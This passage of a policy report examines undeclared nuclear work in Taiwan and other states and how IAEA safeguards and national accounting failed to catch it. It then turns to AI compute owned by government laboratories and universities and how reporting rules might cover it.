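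Two years later INER bought a 40-megawatt research reactor from Canada, and it started up in April 1973. It ran on natural uranium and was the same model as the reactor that produced the plutonium for India's first nuclear test in 1974. In November 1972 American intelligence estimated that it could produce enough plutonium for two weapons a year. In April 1973 State Department scientists acknowledged that a year at full capacity could yield enough plutonium for a test weapon, but only if Taiwan had reprocessing facilities to extract it.

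In February 1973 the US embassy reported that Taiwan regarded the reactor as a military secret. Admiral Hsia Hsin, who was also deputy director of Chungshan, controlled it directly. The reactor had no research programme, which had caused "considerable comment among Chinese and foreigners".

INER was also building a "hot lab", a pilot reprocessing facility. The embassy expected it to produce a few grams of plutonium a year. The next month, Victor Cheng, secretary general of the civilian Atomic Energy Council, gave American officials a much higher figure of 300 g a year, from two fuel elements, according to a State Department cable. He also told them that the laboratory stood next door to Chungshan. At that rate of production, Taiwan would have needed nearly 27 years to make one significant quantity. But running a small facility teaches chemists much of what they need to run a large one, which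 Taiwan was trying to buy abroad.

Taiwan also had a plant that could make twice as much uranium fuel as the research reactor needed. The extra capacity may only reflect hopes for more reactors, but it would also have suited anyone who wanted to irradiate uranium without recording it in the nuclear material accounts.

INER and Chungshan were probably not separate organisations in practice, since three sources seem to describe the same job under different names. Burr says Chang Hsien-yi, who defected in 1988, was INER's deputy director. The Los Angeles Times called him deputy director of the nuclear energy research centre at Chungshan, and Lo and Chung, in *Defector reveals mini-nuke project against China*, call him deputy director of Chungshan's First Institute.

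### The pledge of September 1976

Taiwan had already given up reprocessing once, in early 1973, when pressure from Washington and Bonn stopped it from buying a plant from the West German company Uhde. Cheng had described the plant as small, but other information put its capacity at 50 tons of fuel a year. That November the foreign minister, Shen Chang-huan, told a visiting American team that Taiwan had "definitely dropped" the idea.

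In mid-1976 American embassies reported signs of new negotiations. Rudolf Rometsch, who ran the IAEA's safeguards, was inspecting the reactor and nearby facilities at the time, and his findings raised concern about secret reprocessing. The Washington Post interviewed him and ran a story headlined "Taiwan Seen Reprocessing Nuclear Fuel". Rometsch told American officials he had suggested only that reprocessing might eventually take place at a pilot plant.

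The State Department believed it had "conclusive evidence" that INER was secretly trying to acquire reprocessing technology. In September it insisted that Taiwan do no reprocessing at all. Taiwan replied on 12 September that it would "henceforth not engage in any activities relating to reprocessing". The American ambassador, Leonard Unger, then went to the premier, Chiang Ching-kuo. Chiang tried to confuse the issue before agreeing to stop work on a pilot plant, and within days his cabinet made a public pledge.

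By November Unger was asking about reprocessing again. In January 1977 the State Department learned that INER was in touch with a Dutch company about reprocessing technology. The vice foreign minister, Frederick Chien, seemed bewildered when Unger told him. His surprise may have been genuine, because his ministry gave Washington the assurances but did not run INER.

### The second way out of the fuel pond

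An American team inspected INER that same month. When the visitors explained how restrictive Washington had become about certain kinds of research, INER's leaders "sat in deep silence for several minutes". Joerg Menzel, an American arms-control official who had been on the team, was in Tokyo a few weeks later when someone, probably an IAEA inspector, told him that the reactor's fuel pond had an exit port that safeguards did not cover.

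After irradiated fuel rods leave the reactor, they cool in the pond, where inspectors can count them and watch the exit. Staff could remove rods unseen through a second exit, and a count would not reveal the loss if the rods had never been declared. The second exit was more worrying because INER had spare capacity to make fuel, which it could have used to make undeclared rods.

Burr (2007), in *The Taiwanese Nuclear Case*, writes that Taiwanese officials apparently tried to hide the port from the IAEA. The agency's inspectors blamed Taiwan's lack of cooperation, not the safeguards, although their own arrangements had failed to cover this exit. When Menzel heard about the port, nobody had found evidence of missing fuel. The port shows that diversion was possible, and the apparent attempt to hide it is a reason for suspicion, but neither proves that any rod was removed that way.

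On 26 March 1977 the State Department instructed Unger to present a far wider set of demands. Taiwan was to:

- place all present and future nuclear facilities and material under its cooperation agreement with the United States;
- end fuel-cycle work that involved or led to weapons-usable material, including enrichment and heavy water production;
- suspend the research reactor;
- send all its plutonium to the United States;
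- avoid any programme that Washington, after consultation, judged useful for a nuclear explosive.

The first demand covered Taiwan's whole nuclear programme, which addressed the main weakness of the 1971 safeguards agreement, that it applied only to items on a list. The last gave a foreign government a veto over Taiwanese research. Unger was to justify the demands with the American team's finding that much of INER's work was far more relevant to nuclear explosives than to nuclear power.

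Chiang gave way in April. By early May Taiwan had closed the hot lab, shut down the reactor and ended the Dutch deal. Only a few people at INER knew why the reactor had stopped; the rest heard that it was down for routine maintenance.

In December the State Department's *The Taiwan Research Reactor* (1977) set out the terms the United States offered for restarting the reactor. INER could keep only about 50 irradiated fuel elements, a quarter of a reactor core, in the pond. IAEA staff would measure the spent fuel, watch INER move it to dry storage and seal each storage location. American officials would keep unlimited access to all Taiwanese nuclear facilities. INER also could not chemically analyze irradiated fuel until the two governments had agreed how to tell such analysis from reprocessing. The two were hard to distinguish because both begin with dissolving fuel.

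The longer-term plan was to convert the reactor to enriched fuel, which produces less plutonium, and to ship the spent fuel to the United States, but it moved slowly. According to the National Security Archive's *Chronology of TRR Conversion/Spent Fuel Return Program*, INER disparaged the American conversion plan in October 1980 and proposed a partial one. Meanwhile the reactor discharged 180 spent rods a year. According to an American memo in the National Security Archive's *Taiwan Research Reactor TRR Spent Fuel*, about 2,000 were in storage at some point after June 1982. The titles of American documents listed by ISCAP (2014), the panel that hears appeals over secret government records, show that conversion and fuel removal were still under discussion in late 1987. For ten years INER had a working reactor and a stock of irradiated fuel, and the main step it lacked was reprocessing.

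### Suspected enrichment at Chungshan

The dispute of 1978 centred on Chungshan. When an American team arrived in Taiwan at the end of July, Chungshan's director, General Tang, did not want it to visit, and he did not support his government's public statements against nuclear weapons work. The released cables have large gaps, but Burr concludes from them that Chungshan may have been running a secret uranium enrichment programme. The team could not rule out similar work elsewhere.

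The American secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, wrote to Chiang, who was by then president, about the work at Chungshan and research on separating isotopes with lasers, the method KAERI later used. The letter remains secret. Chiang complained that Washington was treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate", and Unger had never seen him so annoyed.

Within a week Chiang replied that his government was doing no research on enrichment, reprocessing or heavy water production, and that it "has no intention whatsoever to develop nuclear weapons or a nuclear device". American officials found this highly reassuring. Notes for an intelligence briefing from about the same time recorded no evidence of a weapons programme or of an attempt to make fissile material, though they described some of INER's projects as needing close monitoring. But according to the National Security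 Archive, the US embassy concluded that year that Taiwan was keeping the weapons option open.

The enrichment case is the weakest of the three from the 1970s. In 1977 an inspector had seen a gap in the safeguards, but in 1978 there were only suspicions about a laboratory, and the public documents do not establish that anybody enriched uranium there. General Tang's attitude still matters, because a president can keep a promise like this only if he controls the institute that has to carry it out. In January 1979, just after the United States switched recognition to Beijing, a senior Taiwanese official argued for nuclear weapons at a defence symposium. "We need not keep the promise strictly and suffer", he said, though others there opposed him.

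### Chang's defection and the hot cell

Chang Hsien-yi, a colonel and INER's deputy director, disappeared with his family in early January 1988. He had been informing the CIA about the nuclear programme and defected to the United States, according to Cheung's CNN report *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*. In March, Taiwan's defence minister disclosed the warrant for his arrest.

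American officials visited the INER compound soon after Chang left and found a hot cell facility. Burr dates the start of Taiwan's new reprocessing project to 1987, so the facility was probably about a year old at most. On 24 March the Los Angeles Times, relaying the New York Times, reported that Taiwan had stopped building a secret plant that could have produced plutonium. Washington had learned of the plant from Chang.

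The United States insisted that Taiwan dismantle the hot cell and close the research reactor, and Taiwan did both. It also insisted that Chiang's successor, Lee Teng-hui, sign another renunciation of nuclear weapons research. Judging from the titles on ISCAP's list, American officials were writing by May about shipping Taiwan's heavy water away.

The hot cell may not have been "undeclared" in the IAEA's sense. The 1971 agreement required Taiwan to notify the agency before it moved listed material into a new facility, so a hot cell that had not yet received any fuel did not necessarily break that rule. An inspector who checked every item on the agency's list might have found nothing wrong, even though the hot cell violated Taiwan's understandings with Washington, which were stricter than its obligations to the IAEA.

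In a book based on an interview with him, Chang later said that Taiwan planned to carry small nuclear weapons inside the spare fuel tanks of its fighter jets, Lo and Chung report. This claim rests on his word, and he has an interest in showing that the programme was dangerous because that is how he justifies exposing it. The evidence for the reprocessing plant does not depend on his testimony, because American officials saw the hot cell.

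### Did anyone separate plutonium?

In 2004, the year South Korea and Egypt came under investigation, diplomats said that environmental samples pointed to plutonium separation experiments in Taiwan until the mid-1980s. Taiwan's Atomic Energy Council denied that any separation had taken place. But in talks with American officials that November it was much less confident. A leaked cable, the American Institute in Taiwan's *2004 AIT-TECRO JSCCNC* (2004), records what its officials admitted. (The institute has served as the unofficial American mission since the embassy closed in 1979.)

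| Who | Claim | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Burr, 2007 | Taiwan had not yet separated plutonium when the Americans found the hot cell in 1988 | Earlier books and articles |
| Diplomats, 2004 | Taiwan did separation experiments until the mid-1980s | Environmental samples |
| Atomic Energy Council in public, 2004 | Taiwan separated no plutonium | The council's own statement |
| Atomic Energy Council in private, November 2004 | INER could not explain samples suggesting possible nuclear activity in the 1980s | A leaked American cable |

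Burr's account is compatible with the diplomats'. Burr was describing the facility that the Americans found in 1988, while the diplomats were talking about earlier experiments, which could have taken place in another room. The public denial fits badly with the other evidence. David Yao, the council's planning director, told the Americans that INER had not given satisfactory answers about the samples and that some of the people who knew the history had died. An official in that position could say that he knew of no separation, but he could not be sure that none had taken place.

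The cable does not mention plutonium, however, and Taiwan had handled plutonium legitimately. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed*, the United States had supplied Taiwan with separated plutonium and later demanded it back. INER had also worked on removing americium from plutonium, but had apparently stopped by the end of 1977. Old contamination could explain traces of plutonium in a laboratory, but not signs of activity in the 1980s. Some small-scale separation seems more likely than not, but the samples are not public.

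Burr's statement about 1988 is also weaker evidence than the declassified cables around it. He was still waiting for the documents on that episode, and cited David Albright and Corey Gay's 1998 article "Taiwan: Nuclear Nightmare Averted", among other published accounts. Albright and Gay, who were also the first to report the exit port, drew on interviews and Taiwanese publications.

Albright returned to the subject in 2018 with Andrea Stricker in the book *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program*. According to the Barnes & Noble description, they used declassified American documents, Mandarin sources, Chang's own accounts, and interviews with former officials who helped stop or inspect the programme. Documents support the account of the 1970s fairly well. The account of the late 1980s depends more on Chang and on the Americans who acted on his information, all of whom have reason to remember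 the threat as serious.

### What the Atomic Energy Council knew

The civilian council took part in the reprocessing plans in the 1970s. Cheng himself told the Americans about the hot lab, promoted the purchase of a larger plant, and assured them that Taiwan kept no nuclear secrets from its friends. He may have believed that the purpose was civilian, because Taiwan was building nuclear power stations and Shen had argued that it needed a dependable supply of fuel for them.

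But Cheng could hardly have supervised a reactor that an admiral ran as a military secret. By 1977, amid rumours of discontent among Taiwan's nuclear leaders, Unger regarded Cheng as one of the "moderates" whose position Washington should strengthen. The State Department did not fully trust him, and in June it sent him questions about plutonium processing and uranium-233 separation.

INER and the defence establishment most likely bypassed the council in 1987 and 1988. There is no public evidence that the council approved the new hot cell or knew about it. This conclusion rests partly on a lack of evidence, since most of the American files for those years are still closed. But it is consistent with events in 2004, when council officials had to ask INER and Chungshan what had happened at INER in the 1980s.

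The work had support higher up. After the inspection of January 1977, Unger wrote that the government had apparently decided to acquire the capability to make a nuclear explosive. INER also tried to buy reprocessing technology from several foreign companies over several years, which would have been difficult without official backing. Chiang Ching-kuo may have authorised the work and lied about it, or he may have tolerated research whose details he preferred not to know. In either case, giving the council more inspectors would not have helped much unless they had the authority to enter a military site.

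### Safeguards in Taiwan since 1988

An October 1988 State Department document appears, from its title on ISCAP's list, to concern a reorganisation of the Atomic Energy Council. In 2004 Taiwan's government planned to move the council into a new environment ministry. The American Institute in Taiwan worried that the move would weaken the council's independence, and noted that the council's mandate covered only nuclear safety. The regulator is now the Nuclear Safety Commission.

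In 1998 Taiwan agreed in an exchange of letters with the IAEA to apply the measures in the model additional protocol. A Nuclear Safety Commission page updated in December 2025 points out that Taiwan did this much earlier than most IAEA members did. Inspectors make routine and unannounced visits, and the commission keeps a nuclear expert in Austria to work with the IAEA. The American Institute in Taiwan's *Taiwan 123 Agreement*, on nuclear cooperation with the United States, affirms both sides' support for IAEA safeguards and the additional protocol.

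Taiwan was under integrated safeguards by August 2020, according to Defense One (2020). The IAEA introduces these only after reaching a broader conclusion like the one for South Korea, so it must have either received acceptable answers about the samples or decided that the remaining questions no longer mattered.

Taiwan is still not a member of the IAEA, which inspects it under the agreements of 1969 and 1971. In a footnote to a 2025 safeguards report, the IAEA added it to a count of states as "Taiwan, China".

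## What the cases share and where they differ

In all four places, a state research institute did the work, mostly at sites the IAEA already inspected and usually with very little material. The cases differ more in who else knew about the work and how it became known. The table lists South Korea's plutonium experiment and its laser enrichment separately because they were 18 years apart and became known in different ways.

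| | Romania, 1985 | South Korea, 1982 | South Korea, 2000 | Egypt, to 2003 | Taiwan, to 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who did the work | Reactor institute at Pitesti | KAERI chemists in Seoul | About 14 KAERI scientists | Scientists of the Atomic Energy Authority (AEA) | INER, under military control |
| Who in the state knew | Not established | KAERI staff; probably not the ministry at the time | KAERI's president; probably not the ministry until 2004 | AEA researchers; perhaps not its accounting staff | The military, and probably the top leadership |
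| What the books lacked | The separation and its plutonium | The separation and its solution, hidden by a false discard | The uranium metal, the product and the laboratory's purpose | Part of the 1982 stock, later experiments, a pilot plant | Possibly nothing that the 1971 agreement required |
| Amount | 100 mg of plutonium | 0.7 g of plutonium made, under 40 mg in solution | 200 mg of enriched uranium | 67 kg of uranium tetrafluoride and smaller items; 1.4 g of uranium irradiated | No public figure |
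| How it came out | A new government reported it | Environmental samples | A confession before a wider declaration | Published papers | An informant |
| Delay | 6 years | 15 years to the first trace, 22 to the admission | 4½ years | 22 years for the 1982 stock, 1 to 14 for later experiments | About a year for the last hot cell |
| Consequence | Reported to the Security Council for information | "Serious concern", no referral | "Serious concern", no referral | "A matter of concern", no referral | The United States had the hot cell dismantled and the reactor closed |

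The table's row on who knew is the least reliable, because much of it rests on statements by governments and institutes with something to protect. Taiwan also fits the table badly. Its agreement covered only listed items, so an empty hot cell may not have broken any reporting rule, and the best evidence of a breach in Taiwan is a set of unpublished sample results.

### Why such small amounts mattered

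The significant quantity for plutonium, 8 kg, is 80,000 times the 100 mg separated at Pitesti, about 11,000 times South Korea's 0.7 g, and 200,000 times the 40 mg that South Korea's chemists may have had in solution. The significant quantity for low enriched uranium, 75 kg, is more than 3 million times the roughly 20 mg of uranium-235 that the laser experiments produced.

The least alarming material made up the largest shares of a significant quantity. South Korea's 154 kg of natural uranium metal was about 1.5 per cent of one, and Egypt's uranium tetrafluoride was about half a per cent. Amount alone is therefore a poor guide to how worried the IAEA should have been, because it would rank the metal as the greatest concern and the laser enrichment work as the least.

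In September 2004 ElBaradei included uranium conversion in what he called a matter of serious concern in South Korea. But his November report, in which the IAEA explained that judgement, named only enrichment and plutonium separation as the activities that made the case serious. The report treated the small quantities of material as a mitigating point.

Small experiments matter because they teach people how to do the work. Chemists who have dissolved irradiated fuel behind shielding and separated some plutonium know which steps work and which equipment fails. They can learn much of this from a gram, although a full-sized plant presents additional problems. The IAEA wrote in *The Safeguards Statement for 2004* that past cases had shown that tiny quantities can be enough for a country to make progress in nuclear technology, so its evaluations cover research as well as missing significant quantities.

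Herman Nackaerts, then head of IAEA safeguards, said in a 2011 speech that the major challenges had come from states with limited fuel-cycle facilities and had involved previously exempted or undeclared material (quoted in Goldschmidt 2011, *Looking beyond Iran and North Korea*). An inspectorate that allocates effort by declared tonnage will spend little of it in such states.

The cases differed considerably in how much anyone learned. In 1982, KAERI's chemists produced a mixed solution whose plutonium content South Korea could not state, a modest result. The laser team enriched some uranium to 77 per cent, which is impressive regardless of the quantity. Egyptian staff dissolved irradiated samples but extracted nothing. That may be why ElBaradei did not use the word "serious" for Egypt and based his concern on its repeated failures to report.

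Skill alone does not distinguish a worrying experiment from an ordinary one, because a laboratory that makes medical isotopes also learns, legally, to dissolve irradiated uranium. Declaring the work gives the IAEA a chance to ask what it is for, and these institutes denied it that chance by not declaring theirs.

### Where the first lead came from

No national accounting system is known to have supplied the first lead in any of these cases.

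Environmental sampling needed the least help from the people involved. KAERI had to let the inspectors into the hot cell, but the method didn't depend on its staff telling the truth. Sampling worked because the chemistry had taken place at a reactor site that the IAEA already visited. Wipes from a declared hot cell can't detect work done in a building that inspectors never enter.

The IAEA noticed the Egyptian papers in 2004 while updating its general evaluation of the country, and Egypt acknowledged unreported experiments that December. Reading papers takes little effort, but it reveals only published work.

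KAERI apparently confessed to the laser enrichment because it expected sampling. A wider declaration without sampling would have given it much less reason to do so. Romania's disclosure came about only because of a revolution. In Taiwan, the deputy director of the nuclear research institute was a CIA informant. This was the fastest of the five routes and the only one that stopped a project before it was finished, but it depended on having a source inside the institute.

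American and IAEA officials told the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, that stronger safeguards had exposed hidden work in Iran, South Korea and Egypt (*Nuclear Nonproliferation*, 2005). The claim is fair for South Korea, even for the enrichment that no sample had yet revealed. But it is little evidence that the accounting system those stronger measures supplemented was effective.

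National authorities did help later. South Korea's science ministry passed KAERI's confession to the IAEA, and the Egyptian authority found more material once a presidential decree let it search the country. Romania may be an exception to the general pattern. Its new regulator may have found the experiment in its own files, but Blix did not explain in his letter how the authorities discovered it.

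The accounting records also helped once somebody was suspicious, as South Korea's contradictory reports on its fuel assembly show. Good records make a false explanation harder to sustain, but only after somebody asks for one.

### Five ways the accounts failed

Most of what went wrong falls under five headings:

1. Incomplete starting inventory. Egypt omitted material from its first report in 1982, and the omission lasted 22 years.
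2. Unreported use of a declared facility. Staff at Pitesti, Seoul and Inshas used reactors or hot cells that the IAEA knew about for work that it did not.
3. Misused or misunderstood exemptions. KAERI used exempted depleted uranium to prepare for enrichment, and Egypt claimed to be unsure of the rules for small research quantities without having asked for an exemption.
4. An accountant without authority over the operator, or housed with it. Egypt's AEA ran laboratories and kept the national accounts, but lacked power over material elsewhere. South Korea's safeguards experts worked at a centre attached to KAERI.
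5. Direction by part of the state. The clearest example is Taiwan, where an admiral controlled the reactor and the civilian council could not supervise him.

The fourth failure is the most widespread. It also occurred in Romania, where one committee both funded and inspected nuclear research, and in Taiwan, where the council had little control over INER. The fifth is the hardest to establish from documents. It may have occurred in Romania, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

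A single experiment can involve several of these problems. The laser work combined exempted uranium, metal that was not in the accounts and a control centre too close to the institute, so correcting the exemption would have left the other two problems in place. The uranium metal does not fit the first heading, since KAERI made it after South Korea's initial report, but the effect was similar because no later inventory would show it as missing.

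South Korea's false discard belongs under the second heading, although in that case somebody also had to invent an entry.

### Why the Board reported Romania but not South Korea or Egypt

In 1992 the Board of Governors treated one Romanian experiment as non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. It did not report South Korea in 2004 or Egypt in 2005, although their undeclared work was more varied and lasted longer.

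The IAEA's Statute obliges the Board to report a case once it has found a breach, as Blix noted in the letter that the United Nations circulated. But the Board can choose whether to make that finding. It made none for South Korea or Egypt, and ended each discussion with a conclusion by its chair instead of a resolution.

The official defence is mainly that the amounts were small and the states cooperated. Both points appear in the IAEA's published conclusion on South Korea. Goldschmidt thinks that in Egypt's case the Board probably also considered the age of some of the work, the published papers and its own recent leniency towards South Korea.

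None of this distinguishes South Korea from Romania, whose experiment was also tiny and long finished. Romania reported it without being asked, as far as anyone knows, while South Korea had refused two visits and denied using nuclear material in its laser programme. The Board thanked Romania but still reported the case to the UN Security Council.

Goldschmidt argues that concealing nuclear material, or failing to declare it over a long period, is non-compliance whatever the Director General, ElBaradei, calls it. ElBaradei wrote that Iran and Libya had breached their "obligation to comply", but that South Korea and Egypt had "failed to report" as their agreements required. Goldschmidt thinks the Board should not have relied on this difference in wording. He also argues that publishing the work does not excuse a failure to declare it, because a state with a secret programme could then publish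 something about it somewhere and claim a minor oversight.

His argument about amounts is weaker. He points out that Iran had used only 1.6 kg of uranium hexafluoride to test centrifuges, and that the Board did not consider this trivial. But centrifuges enrich uranium, so if the skill gained matters more than the weight of material, Iran's tests were more serious than most of what Egypt failed to report.

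#### Politics in November 2004

Goldschmidt believes politics played a dominant part in the Board's decision on South Korea. The Board had not yet formally found Iran in non-compliance, so reporting South Korea first would have been awkward. South Korea was also taking part in the six-country talks on North Korea's nuclear programme.

The journalist Gareth Porter, drawing partly on the Washington Post, gives a more detailed account in an Inter Press Service article republished by Global Issues. He writes that South Korean officials pressed ElBaradei to leave the enrichment out of his report and threatened to undermine his re-election. Some American officials were ready to refer South Korea, an ally, to set a precedent for referring Iran. Then Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment, which removed the immediate prospect of an Iranian referral. Secretary of State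 Colin Powell told the South Koreans that Washington would accept their explanation.

If that is right, the timing of the Iranian negotiations influenced the outcome more than favouritism towards an American ally did. Porter calls South Korea's violations at least as bad as Iran's, comparing the 3.5 kg of uranium metal used in South Korea's laser experiments with 8 kg in Iran's. But Goldschmidt, who thinks the Board was wrong about South Korea, still considers Iran's violations much more severe. Iran's violations included undeclared experiments with about 400 kg each of uranium tetrafluoride and uranium dioxide, and he saw no sign of military involvement in South Korea or Egypt.

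The IAEA promised in that report to investigate the enrichment further, contrary to Porter's claim that ElBaradei gave no hint of any need to find out who had authorised it. Romania is therefore a better comparison than Iran for arguing that the Board was inconsistent.

The different treatment continued. In its statement for 2004, the IAEA grouped South Korea with Iran and Libya as states that had failed to report nuclear activities "of varying significance". The opening summary of its *Safeguards Statement for 2005* singled out Iran, which the Board had by then found in non-compliance. According to Goldschmidt, Iran has since tried to exploit the Board's inconsistency. Iran also disputes that the Board had any legal basis for reporting it.

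#### A default rule

Goldschmidt wants the Board to treat any special report on a single country as a report of non-compliance unless the report says otherwise. The Board could still decide that the circumstances did not warrant a formal finding. He also wants the Board to pass resolutions acknowledging that South Korea and Egypt had been in non-compliance, and to send both cases to the Security Council for information only.

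Governments may be less willing to confess if doing so gets them referred to the Security Council. Goldschmidt offers Libya as a counterexample. After the Board reported it to the Council in 2004, the Council welcomed its cooperation, the United States lifted sanctions, and by 2008 Libya had a seat on the Council. But Libya had given up a weapons programme and could expect something in return. South Korea had no such concession to offer, and its hard lobbying suggests that it feared even a mild referral.

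Goldschmidt also considers whether IAEA staff might avoid special reports and put bad news in the annual safeguards report instead. In early 2009 he thought this risk was very low, but that June he complained that the agency had been slow to tell the Board about new findings in Egypt and had done so in the annual report. The Egyptian case suggests that the rule would also need a reporting deadline.

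Goldschmidt has the better legal argument. The Board's reasons would justify a mild response, but it could have responded mildly and still acknowledged the breach, as it had with Romania. In 2011 he was still asking the Board to acknowledge that South Korea and Egypt had been in non-compliance.

### Goldschmidt's proposal to evaluate national systems

Goldschmidt (2009), in *Concrete Steps to Improve the Nonproliferation Regime*, also recommended that the Board ask IAEA staff to evaluate how effective and independent each national accounting system is, starting with states that have already broken their agreements.

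As his main evidence, Goldschmidt wrote two years later that the national system was not fully independent of the operators and the state authorities in any state the IAEA had publicly cited for failing to report nuclear material and activities. He wrote that these systems also failed to give inspectors unrestricted access and cooperation. The states he listed were Iraq, North Korea, Iran, Libya, South Korea, Egypt and Syria.

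This pattern does not show that weak independence caused the failures. Goldschmidt quotes the IAEA's safeguards report for 2010, which says that some states still had no national system and that others lacked the necessary authority, independence from operators, resources or technical skill. Many of those states may have hidden nothing. A fair test would compare them with the countries on Goldschmidt's list, but he does not do this. Several countries on his list also had secret programmes directed by national leaders, which a more independent accounting office could hardly have stopped.

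The four cases themselves provide a better argument for the proposal, because the weak institutions were easier to see than the undeclared work. Romanian law put the promotion and control of nuclear activities under one committee. In South Korea, an organisation chart would have shown that the nuclear-control centre was attached to the institute it was supposed to help check. An evaluator could have objected to either arrangement without finding any plutonium.

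Goldschmidt compares such evaluations to the reviews that the IAEA already makes of national safety regulators. In 2007 a review team told Japan to ensure that its nuclear inspectors could enter a site at any time, interview people and ask for documents. Accounting inspectors need the same powers. Such reviews are limited, however, because only the government can grant the powers that reviewers recommend.

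Evaluation would help most with the fourth of the five failures and might help with the first three, because an independent office is more likely to question an old inventory or a claimed exemption. It would help least where part of the state directs the undeclared work, because a government can show reviewers a well-staffed accounting office while keeping that office out of a military laboratory.

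### What four exposed cases cannot show

All four cases are known because somebody discovered the undeclared work. They show how accounts can fail, but not how often, because nobody has counted the institutes that did similar work and were never caught.

The sample is also skewed towards work that left evidence outsiders could obtain, such as particles in a hot cell, papers in a library or the account of a colleague willing to talk. An institute that used an unknown building, published nothing and kept its staff loyal would not appear in the table. The delays, which range from one year to 22, are biased low because they cover only work that eventually became known. Work still hidden after 30 years would raise the average, but it is not counted.

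The cases also leave out successes by national systems. If a national inspector finds an unrecorded gram of nuclear material and has the institute report it that month, the correction probably attracts no attention outside the IAEA. These cases therefore do not show that national systems never catch anything.

The IAEA could not supply the missing rate either. GAO found in 2005 that the agency had no system for measuring how well it detected undeclared activities, and safeguards experts warned that a determined country could still conceal a weapons programme. At the time, 120 of the 189 parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty had no additional protocol in force. For 2004, the IAEA concluded for only 21 states that there was no sign of undeclared material or activities. Romania was among them for the first time, 12 years after it reported the plutonium.

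There may well have been more recent failures that the public never heard about. Goldschmidt repeats a rumour that the unpublished part of the safeguards report for 2010 recorded two states that had failed to report material and three that had refused environmental sampling. He could not confirm it and urged the agency to name the countries.

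## AI compute held by government laboratories and universities, and who must report it

Government laboratories and universities own AI compute, much as the nuclear institutes at Pitesti and Inshas owned reactors and hot cells. They have far less than companies do, but some of their machines could train a large AI model in a few weeks. The main AI laws mostly regulate model developers, so they would not require the owner of such a machine to report it.

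The hardware is mainly clusters of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. NVIDIA's H100, a common yardstick, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision widely used to train AI. An exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations a second, roughly the speed of a thousand H100s.

### A shrinking share of a growing total

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) collects public data on about 500 systems. Governments and universities owned about 60 per cent of the combined performance in 2019 and about 15 per cent in 2025. Companies' share rose from under 40 per cent to about 80 per cent. The rest had mixed owners or were private projects with substantial government funding.

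In 2019 the leading machine was Summit, which had 27,648 chips and belonged to Oak Ridge, a US government laboratory in Tennessee. By March 2025 it was Colossus, a cluster of 200,000 chips owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. Colossus cost an estimated $7 billion, while the two most expensive government projects cost $600 million each.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that helped produce the dataset, estimates that during those years compute grew 1.8 times a year in public clusters and 2.7 times a year in private ones. At 1.8 times a year, public compute would have multiplied 34-fold in six years, even as its share of the total fell sharply.

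The true public share is probably below even 15 per cent, because the dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of world capacity and Pilz and colleagues think it covers government systems much better than company ones. If it included every public system but only 15 per cent of all capacity, the public share would be about 2 per cent. Any public systems it missed, including secret ones, would raise that figure.

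Later figures also suggest that government laboratories and universities hold a small share. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That leaves 29 per cent for everyone else, including all other companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world total at more than the equivalent of 15 million H100s.

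The State of AI Report's *Compute Index* (2026), with data to 1 October, lists thirteen public systems built from H100-generation chips. Together they have about 63,000 chips, less than a third as many as Colossus and about 0.4 per cent of the world total. The index covers only NVIDIA chips, so it leaves out the largest American government machines, which use AMD or Intel chips. Adding those would raise the public total considerably but leave it far below the companies' holdings.

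Ordinary campus clusters are smaller still. According to *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (2025), the shared systems at the top 50 or so American universities typically have a few hundred to a few thousand servers. Many of those servers may have no AI chips. Even the most powerful systems tend to peak between 0.1 and 10 petaflops (10 petaflops is a hundredth of an exaflop).

Governments are starting more AI projects. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, tracks government-backed projects and found more new infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024. Some of these will be hard to classify as public or private. South Korea's government bought 6,120 GPUs that NHN Cloud operates and 2,040 that Kakao operates, but the State of AI Report lists them under the companies' names. A registry that covered only the chips public bodies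 operate would miss all 8,160.

### Lux at Oak Ridge, and a bigger machine that nobody has built

The Lux supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory opened to scientific users in November 2026. According to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026), it has more than 4,000 AMD chips in just over 500 servers. The laboratory's computing facility operates Lux, and AMD supplied most of the hardware and some of the money under what the laboratory calls a co-investment model.

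Lux supplies 3.5 million node-hours a year (a node-hour is one node running for one hour). Half go to the Genesis Mission, the US government's AI-for-science programme, whose first projects on Lux include designing fusion plants and forecasting river flows. The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026) reports that the other half is available to AMD, while TechRadar describes that half as for sale.

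Both descriptions can be true if AMD sells its half. A government laboratory would then run the machine while a company decided who used much of it. Because both sides put in money, it is also unclear which of them a registry should list as the owner.

Lux would be too small for Pilz and colleagues' dataset, which includes a system only if it has at least 1 per cent of the performance of the world's leading machine when it opens. Musk says that Colossus 2, the successor to Colossus, has 550,000 of NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips. One per cent of that is 5,500 chips, each about as fast as one of Lux's. Because the cut-off rises with the largest company cluster, it will exclude more public machines each year, even as those machines become more capable.

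The Energy Department plans much larger systems at Argonne, its laboratory near Chicago. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* describes a system called Solstice with 100,000 Blackwell chips and a smaller one called Equinox with 10,000. The department said construction for Equinox would begin immediately and delivery was expected in 2026. But Argonne's *Next-Generation AI Systems* describes both systems as in the planning stages, and the State of AI Report still quoted that description in October 2026.

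In July 2026 Argonne asked how companies could help it build a supercomputing centre with 100,000 GPUs. *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) reports that the laboratory expected private investors to provide at least $6 billion over the first 18 months, and that NVIDIA had agreed to supply chips. Smith does not mention Solstice, but it has the same site, supplier and number of chips, so the two may be the same project.

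Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, has noted that it is unclear who is paying for Solstice or where it will be. If private investors finance most of it, Solstice could sit on government land and serve government scientists without belonging to the government.

### Isambard-AI at Bristol

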